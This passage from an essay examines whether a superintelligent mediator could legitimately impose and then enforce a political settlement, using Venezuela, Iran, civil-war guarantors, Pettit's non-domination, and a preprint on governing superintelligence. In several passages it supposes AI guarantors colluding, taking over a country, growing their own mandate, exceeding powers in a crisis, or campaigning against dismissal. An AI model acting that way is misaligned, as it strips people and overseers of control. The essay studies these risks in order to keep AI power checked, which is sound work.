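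Eleven months later Rodríguez was still in charge. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports that there was no election date on 3 December. The American government wanted Venezuela to renew its supreme court and electoral council first. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would start a six-month period for calling an election. Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026) reports that she has called holding elections before rebuilding the country irresponsible. An opposition delegation was negotiating with the government, with American support, but Machado said in October that the opposition wasn't part of the talks.

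Venezuelans' gratitude didn't extend to this arrangement. By April almost 90% disapproved of President Trump's support for Rodríguez (Padgett, *Poll finds Venezuelans' view of Delcy Rodríguez*, 2026), and by November eight in ten disapproved of how he was handling Venezuela (Runrun.es, *Trump insiste en que en Venezuela lo aman, pero su aprobación cayó*, 2026). Both figures come from Meganálisis, which often finds near-unanimity, so they may be too high. But a mediator would have been badly wrong to take the January polls as permission for everything that followed, because people had approved the removal of one man and most had said they wanted an election soon.

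In Iran, a 39-day American and Israeli war in 2026 killed the supreme leader but left the Islamic Republic in place. For *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (2026), GAMAAN asked 31,450 people in June whether they had favoured foreign military intervention before the war and whether they favoured it now. Support fell from 46% to 42% and opposition rose from 31% to 35%. The pre-war figures rely on people's memories of their opinions. GAMAAN's volunteers probably lean towards the political opposition, so support in the whole population may have been lower.

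Surveys of random samples of Iranians have found very different views. Gallagher and Ramsay (2026), in *Trumpovy fantazie o změně režimu neměly nikdy šanci*, the Czech version of an English article, combined 15 surveys from 2014 to 2024. The share of Iranians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 26.5% to 14.3% after Washington left the nuclear agreement in 2018. Even this minority was keener on diplomacy than other Iranians. They conclude that the large pro-American public expected to welcome outside pressure mostly didn't exist. Some respondents may have hidden pro-American views because they feared the authorities, but that wouldn't easily explain the fall.

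GAMAAN also asked about the agreement that the United States signed with the Islamic Republic, in which the Iranian people had no part. Of those surveyed, 68% thought it didn't serve the Iranian people, including majorities of both the government's strongest supporters and those who wanted to overthrow it.

### The price of waiting

If a government is killing people, more will die while a mediator waits for consent. Suppose repression kills 2,000 people a year, a successful transition would end the killing, and a failed one would kill 40,000. If the mediator imposes a change now, the change has a one-in-two chance of failing, so the expected number of deaths is 20,000. If the mediator waits until people have agreed, the chance of failure drops to one in five, and the expected number of deaths is 8,000 plus 2,000 for each year of waiting.

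Consent saves 12,000 expected lives by making failure less likely, but repression kills 2,000 people during each year of delay. Waiting for consent therefore saves lives overall only if it takes less than six years. That limit would fall to two years if consent reduced the chance of failure only to 40%, or to a little over 14 months if repression killed 10,000 people a year.

The mediator wouldn't know how long consent would take. Suppose it will take three years with a probability of two in three, and fifteen years otherwise. The average wait is seven years, so waiting however long it takes would lead to 22,000 expected deaths, more than imposing the change now. Waiting three years and then imposing the change if people still hadn't agreed would lead to 18,000, the fewest of the three options.

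Under this plan, the mediator would ask for the population's agreement while intending to go ahead after three years even without it. The deadline might be defensible if people hadn't answered because the ruler had stopped them from meeting. But if they had considered the plan and refused, the deadline would overrule them, and it would be misleading to call the first three years a consultation.

The calculation also depends on numbers nobody knows. A mediator can't infer from Downes and Monten's work that a particular imposed change has a 50% chance of failing, and a superintelligence has no record of its own to learn from. A small error in either probability could change the answer. During the wait, the ruler might die, or he might automate his police and make a later transition harder. A successful coup could also frighten other rulers into more repression, causing deaths in countries the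 calculation doesn't include.

It also matters who bears the risk. People who join a dangerous uprising have accepted the danger, but an imposed transition could kill people who had never heard of the plan. The mediator would be more directly responsible for deaths in a war it started than for deaths it failed to prevent. Some philosophers give that difference little weight, but most people give it some.

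Choosing a constitution also has value apart from its results. Imagine two countries with the same constitution, equally peaceful and equally rich. In one, the citizens argued for years and wrote it themselves, while in the other a machine installed it overnight. Someone in the second country could reasonably feel that others had settled the most important question in her public life without her. This loss is hard to measure in lives, and it would be wrong for the mediator to decide on people's behalf how many lives it is worth.

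People might also be less patient than the mediator. They might see the same figures and choose to take the 50% risk now, as protesters in many countries have taken terrible risks. The change would then have their consent, and waiting for better odds would be paternalism. Asking people how much danger they would accept is therefore more useful than assuming the cautious option is the one that respects them.

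### Approval after the fact

If people later vote for a change that somebody imposed on them, they might seem to have consented after all. Gerald Dworkin suggested something similar about children in 1972. He argued that parents may override a child's wishes partly because the child will come to see that they were right, and he called this "future-oriented consent". Adults under a dictatorship aren't children, but a mediator much more intelligent than they are might find the comparison tempting.

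Later approval has several weaknesses as a justification. An imposed change may help produce its own approval, as the German evidence suggested, and the people it killed can't be asked whether they approve. Approval can also change. In polls for ABC News and other broadcasters, about half of Iraqis said in early 2004 that the invasion had been right. That share fell to 37% in August 2007, during the worst of the war, and returned to about half by early 2008. If the invasion's rightness depended on later approval, it would have changed twice within four years.

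Later approval also comes too late to guide the mediator's decision. At that point, the mediator has only a prediction that people will approve. If Japan's voters had rejected their constitution in 1955, it would have been too late for MacArthur to decide against having it drafted.

A later vote is still valuable because it can give the current government the people's authority, even if it can't make the original act permissible. A patient can be glad she had an operation and still be angry that the surgeon never asked her. Similarly, the Japanese could accept their constitution as their own while thinking that the Americans had no right to write it in secret.

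That kind of acceptance counts only if people could have rejected the new order without intolerable hardship, after hearing from those who wanted to reject it. They must also be able to reject it later, since approval in the first grateful months may not last, as the Venezuelan polls suggest. A mediator that is confident people would accept the order under these conditions in ten years should consider whether it could ask them now. If it could, that confidence is a reason to ask first, because if people do approve, the vote will only have delayed the settlement by the time it took to hold.

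## Enforcing the settlement and ending the mediator's power

Once people have approved a settlement, somebody has to make the ruler, and later the new government, keep it. South Africa could give much of that job to a court, but a country leaving a dictatorship may have no court that anyone trusts. A superintelligence could enforce almost any agreement, but it would then have more power over the country than the ruler ever had, and the settlement was meant to stop anyone from having that kind of power.

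### What guarantors have done in civil wars

Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from civil wars. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) found that only 20% of 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between countries. She attributes the difference to a severe commitment problem. Two countries that make peace can each keep an army, but the sides in a civil war have to disband theirs or merge them, so each loses its means of enforcing the deal as soon as it starts to comply.

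In six of the wars an outside power guaranteed a settlement, and all six settlements succeeded. Only 2 of the other 35 wars ended in a successful settlement, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of a guarantee, because in most of the 35 the two sides never held formal talks. It is fairer to compare only the 17 wars with formal talks, where settlements succeeded in all six wars with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without one. Those two were in Colombia and Yemen, where the parties had no organised armies of their own to disband. In *Committing to Peace*, which covers the years up to 1992, Walter finds that 62% of negotiations led to a signed agreement, but the parties never carried out almost half of those agreements.

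Two problems weaken the perfect record. Walter counted a massive foreign army as a guarantee if it brought peace, so success was partly built into the definition. Some of the successes also look worse in hindsight. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia guaranteed Sudan's 1972 settlement, but he lost his throne two years later, and the war resumed in 1983. An Arab force, mostly Syrian, guaranteed Lebanon's 1976 settlement, but the Lebanese went on fighting until 1990, and the Syrian army didn't leave until 2005.

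Later research is mixed. In *Ending Civil Wars*, Toft used data from 1940 to 2002 and found that peace was more likely to last after a rebel victory than after a negotiated settlement. This seems to favour a liberator over a mediator. However, people tend to negotiate when both sides can still fight, so the wars that end in settlements may be harder cases to begin with. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), a review that Walter wrote with two colleagues, reports a strong link between peacekeepers and peace across many studies, despite some well-known problems with the research.

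Most people under a dictatorship have no army to disband, but a dissident who comes out of hiding also gives up her protection. According to Walter, a guarantor's promise is believable only if the guarantor has its own interest in keeping it, enough force to punish whoever breaks the deal, and a way to show it is prepared to use that force. A superintelligence would easily have enough force. But a mediator that wants nothing for itself has no interest of its own in staying, so its promise is only as reliable as its instructions, which its controllers might change.

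Walter noticed that weak guarantees worked when the settlement divided power carefully. Haile Selassie offered Sudan's rebels little more than his word, but the agreement gave the south its own government, tax revenue and half the posts in the army's southern command. In Nicaragua in 1989, the guarantee consisted of 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers. The 1958 settlement in Lebanon, by contrast, included little power-sharing and came with 14,000 American troops. A superintelligence could therefore design terms that need less enforcement, and leave the enforcement to somebody weaker.

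### Why a friendly master is still a master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit developed the main argument against relying on a benevolent enforcer. He holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody could interfere in their choices at will and "with impunity" (quoted in *Digital Domination*, 2025). In his example, a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes isn't free, because the rider still holds the reins.

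A government can interfere with people without dominating them. Collecting taxes interferes with everyone, but citizens who can challenge a tax in public, in court and at elections have some control over it. Pettit's informal test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence, arguing that even a kind one would keep us as pets. It might ask what we wanted and do only that, but the final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow thinks it would have to be unable to act against our interests. A guarantee that it would never want to harm us isn't enough, because it still could. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit. He also points out that a machine with permanently fixed motives would keep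 any mistake its makers made about our interests.

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter, reject Pettit's idea of freedom. Carter thinks freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a power that will almost certainly never interfere takes away hardly any freedom. On this view, people who exchange a violent ruler for a well-aligned guarantor gain an enormous amount of freedom. They gain something on Pettit's view too, since the guarantor stops the ruler from dominating them. But a superintelligence might remain permanently, unlike a ruler, who eventually dies.

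Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that if we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence because it would dominate us, as Sparrow argues, then we shouldn't want a good God to exist either. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy. He prefers a future in which a machine can act against humanity's interests and stops the attack to one in which it can't and lets the attack happen. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody being able to stop us for the right reasons, but he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to stop us.

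Luck's example is persuasive because the victims are outsiders. It supports a guarantor that could prevent a freed country from massacring a minority, but gives much less support to one that overrules people about their own constitution, where they can harm only themselves and the guarantor has to decide what counts as harm.

### Rules, rivals and renewed consent

Three common proposals for making an enforcer's power acceptable are to bind it by rules, divide it among several systems, and ask people to renew their consent.

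In an emergency, the Romans could appoint a dictator, but their rules limited his term to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the job in 458 BC, won his war in sixteen days and went home. The limit worked as long as powerful Romans expected each other to respect it, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

A superintelligence could break any rule that only humans enforced, so the rule would hold only if the machine chose to obey it, as a well-intentioned mediator presumably would. Rules would still be useful, because a well-meaning machine could see from them where to stop, and everyone else could see what to complain about. They don't answer Sparrow, because people would still depend on the machine continuing to obey. A rule would be more secure if its enforcer were unable to break it. The mediator could hand over to a much simpler system that can only count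 the soldiers in each barracks and publish the result. Rousseau similarly wanted his lawgiver to draft the constitution and hold no office under it.

Suppose three systems guard the settlement, and each has a 10% chance of being faulty. A faulty system refuses to enforce the settlement when it should, and goes along with any abuse of power. The table shows the probabilities if the faults are independent.

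| Who must agree before the guarantor acts | Deal enforced when needed | Abuse possible |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 90% | 10% |
| All three systems | 73% | 0.1% |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 3% |

Requiring all three to agree almost rules out abuse, but it weakens the guarantee. In the earlier bargaining example, the ruler would sign only if the promise made to him had at least an 87.5% chance of holding, so a 73% chance wouldn't satisfy him. Letting any two act looks like a good compromise if faults are independent, but they are unlikely to be if the systems come from similar companies and training data. If half of each system's 10% chance of a fault comes from a flaw all three share, the chance of abuse is at least 5% under any of these arrangements.

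The systems could also collude, as in *AI 2027*. Relying on several systems is safer than relying on one, but even if they never collude, people would depend on a balance of power that they can't control.

People could vote every few years on whether to keep the guarantor. A vote to keep it would be evidence that they were content with it, and perhaps a reason for it to carry on. But the vote would give them control only if a no vote would remove the guarantor even when it wanted to stay. If the guarantor has kept the peace for ten years and nobody else has learned how, people may renew its mandate because they fear what would follow. Human institutions would then get further out of practice with each renewal.

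### Rost's six conditions

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to test such an arrangement. It is a single-author preprint, and Rost runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI. Rost imagines a superintelligence with legal authority over one limited area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the superintelligence's role, and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost also assumes that the superintelligence at least tries to do its job. The paper then sets six conditions and treats the arrangement as inadequate if it fails any of them.

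| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | It has to explain itself, and somebody can penalise it | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, but open to dispute |
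| Non-domination | People can contest and control what it does | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | The country can cope if it breaks down | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost defines a structural failure as one that comes from the gap in ability itself and gets worse as the gap widens. Several systems that check each other might fix the problem of resilience, and independent judges who enforce the limits of the mandate might fix subsidiarity. Legitimacy is harder to fix. A determined reader could follow even a judge's difficult 200-page ruling, but if no human can follow a superintelligence's reasoning, nobody can tell whether its reasons are acceptable. In his work on non-domination, Pettit never explained how people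 could contest the decisions of something that outperforms them at everything, because he had no need to. Rost thinks redesigning institutions won't solve the problem of legitimacy or non-domination.

The preprint's most useful idea is that the usual safeguards might all fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace him. One check can make up for the failure of another because the legislators and their advisers know enough economics to judge the bank's work. Overseers who can't judge a superintelligence's work can't make good use of its explanations, question it effectively, or know when to replace it.

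An obvious objection is that a superintelligence was bound to fail Rost's test, because the test takes conditions from democratic theory and applies them to something defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows the test isn't impossible to pass, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could have passed it, because none of those institutions involves a superhuman mind.

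The verdict on legitimacy also seems too pessimistic for a guarantor with a simple job. Ordinary people can check whether the soldiers have left the television station without understanding how a superintelligence thinks. Rost similarly suggests that such a system should work only in areas where people can judge it by its results. Giving the guarantor a simple job doesn't help with non-domination, because the guarantor might still be able to do anything else it liked.

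### Does superintelligence end democracy by default?

A more pessimistic online essay from 2026 argues that "by strong default" even an aligned superintelligence would end liberal democracy, because democracy relies on nobody being strong enough to defeat everybody else. If an American defence agency built the first superintelligence and the head of the project decided to take over, the president could send the army, but the superintelligence would defeat it. Congress would have even fewer options. From then on, democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the superintelligence allowed it to.

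The essay describes two ways to avoid this outcome. Progress might be slow and many groups might have comparable systems, or the superintelligence might itself refuse orders that violate people's liberties. For the second, someone would have to train it to refuse while others could still supervise them. Its refusals might also make liberal democracy permanent and prevent people from finding something better.

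One commenter objected that Oppenheimer didn't use the atomic bomb to seize power, and that officials would step in before a rogue project got that far. This is a fair point about the motives of the people involved, but Oppenheimer had no bombs of his own, and a bomb can't run a country for its owner. Another commenter thought there would probably be many superintelligences rather than one, which is plausible and would weaken the argument considerably. A third asked why anyone would restrain a benevolent superintelligence with fixed rules when it could do what was best in each case. Pettit would answer that people who live by somebody else's case-by-case judgement are dominated, however good that judgement is.

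The most relevant comment came from someone outside the United States, who noted that more than 95% of humanity isn't American and would have no say in what happened next. Rost examines authority that people have properly granted, while the essay is about authority that somebody has seized. A small country with a foreign guarantor might find it hard to tell the two apart.

### What an exit would need

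Human guarantors have found it hard to leave. The 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia created a High Representative to oversee civilian matters. In 1997 foreign governments let the High Representative impose laws and dismiss elected officials, and in 2004 Paddy Ashdown, the British politician who then held the post, removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in one day. The governments planned to close the office in 2007, but it was still open in 2025. Many of its decisions were defensible, and with each crisis the governments had another reason to keep it open.

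A superintelligent guarantor would therefore need a narrow mandate, written as a list of tasks, such as counting soldiers and guarding ballot boxes. Rost describes three ways a mandate can grow. Legislators might hand over more tasks because the machine does them well, the machine might exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards, or the limits might be too vague to enforce. The warning sign is likely to be something popular, such as the machine clearing a ten-year backlog of land disputes that nobody had assigned to it. Most people would be grateful, and hardly anyone would want to object.

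An **end date** shows that the guarantor is temporary, but it also lets the ruler know how long he has to wait. Walter found that fighting resumed in Laos and Vietnam after foreign forces left, and thought they had done little good because everyone knew they were going. It might work better to tie departure to events, such as two honest elections and one peaceful change of government, with a final deadline in case these never happen. The date no longer limits the guarantor's stay if officials keep adding conditions or the guarantor keeps finding that the country isn't quite ready.

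Human institutions would need practice at enforcing the settlement before the guarantor left. Judges could decide cases about the settlement while the guarantor stayed silent, and it could switch itself off for a month each year so that everyone could see what went wrong. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consult a program that predicts reoffending but may not base a sentence on it alone. That rule works when a judge can sensibly disagree with the program. If judges with access to a superintelligence never disagree with it, they are no longer deciding cases themselves, even if every ruling is correct.

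The population would also need the power to dismiss the guarantor without the guarantor's help. As Rost says, an override is worthless if the people who have it lack the ability to use it. A court might hold the keys to the guarantor's computers inside the country, for example. But if a simple majority can dismiss the guarantor, a minority can quickly lose its protection, so each protected group might need a veto over the removal of its own protection. Signs that the power was failing would include the guarantor campaigning to keep its job, or people voting to dismiss it and noticing no difference.

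Even a successful dismissal wouldn't remove all the superintelligence's power. Unlike a former president, it would still be far more capable than anyone else, and copies of it would probably be running abroad. Pettit would say it still dominated the country if it could come back whenever it liked. Deleting every copy would solve this, but only if people could be sure that none was left.

Finally, there should be a way to **reverse at least most of the settlement**. People can restore an old electoral law, but they can't erase the memory of a prisoner's release or make a secret police archive secret again after everyone has read it. The mediator could delay irreversible changes for as long as possible and set dates for reviewing the others. A few clauses have to be difficult to reverse, because a ruler won't give up his army for an amnesty that the next parliament could cancel. This safeguard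 would have failed if a large majority had opposed a clause for years and nobody had a lawful way to change it.

### Keeping the arrival of superintelligence reversible

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommendation, tries to preserve the ability to reverse course before superintelligence exists. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a cautious decade of solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping everything reversible. As 80,000 Hours explains, the United States and China would ban rapid advances driven by AI systems that do AI research. Data centres that train the most advanced systems would publish their methods, and several companies in several countries could reach similar levels of ability.

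These measures would help with some of the problems above. Published training methods would make it easier to find hidden loyalties in a mediator, and several comparable systems could check each other. If an early system turned out to be a mistake, people would still be strong enough to stop using it. But people can reverse such a mistake only until superintelligence arrives, which is when a mediator would start work.

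The plan offers much less to people in authoritarian states, because spreading AI among countries doesn't spread it to the people within them. China's ruler would stay in power and share in the technology, and his citizens would have no new way to remove him. A balance of power between the United States and China might protect each government from the other and make both harder to overthrow. It would also make a coup like the one in *AI 2027* less likely, which is an advantage for people who object to being freed without their consent.

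### Who controls the developer?

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that when an AI's values coerce people, the main coercer is whoever chose those values, not the AI. By the same reasoning, people who live under a superintelligent guarantor are partly subject to the company that trained it. Even if they had the right to dismiss the guarantor, they might be unable to stop the company from changing the guarantor's instructions overnight.

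The company must answer to its own government. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that American politicians would be unlikely to leave superintelligence in private hands if they believed it was coming, and noted that the United States already has the legal means to take over. After a takeover, the guarantor of another country's freedom would be an arm of American foreign policy, and its promises might last only until the next American election.

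The settlement could require a fixed version of the guarantor, with a public digital fingerprint that experts from several countries could check, and allow updates only if the population's representatives agreed. This would stop the developer from quietly changing the system, but it would also delay repairs, and the representatives probably couldn't understand the updates they were approving. Laws in the developer's own country that let outsiders inspect how companies train such systems would help, but they would depend on voters there, who may not care much about a small foreign country.

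### If people vote for the old order

In January 1935, the people of the Saar, a German-speaking region that the League of Nations had governed for fifteen years, voted on whether to stay under the League, join France or return to Germany, where Hitler had been in power for two years. The League ran the vote and brought in about 3,300 foreign soldiers to keep order. Around 90% chose Germany. Nazi supporters had intimidated their opponents during the campaign, but the ballot was secret, and most voters probably did want to rejoin Germany. The League handed the region over six weeks later, and thousands of people fled.

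A freed population might make a similar choice after a few years of high prices and quarrelling politicians. As argued earlier, a mediator can warn people and ask them to keep the decision reversible, but it then has to accept the vote. A guarantor has a further difficulty because it promised to protect the settlement that people are voting to end. Blocking the result would make it the ruler, but simply leaving would abandon everyone who spoke out because they trusted its promise.

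Luck's argument suggests a way to separate these duties. A majority can give up its own power to choose a government, but that doesn't entitle it to have the minority jailed. The guarantor could let the old order return while continuing to protect the people who had relied on its guarantee, at least until they could leave. It would have to announce this before the first vote, because otherwise it would be giving itself a new power after losing.

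The settlement could also require two votes a year apart, so that one bad winter doesn't decide the matter. The second vote wouldn't be fair if the old ruler's supporters had already taken over the police, so they shouldn't hold any offices until after that vote. Children couldn't vote, and would grow up without the choice their parents had. They and everyone who voted against the old order would need a way to leave without the returning ruler's permission, and before the first vote, other countries would have to agree to take them in.
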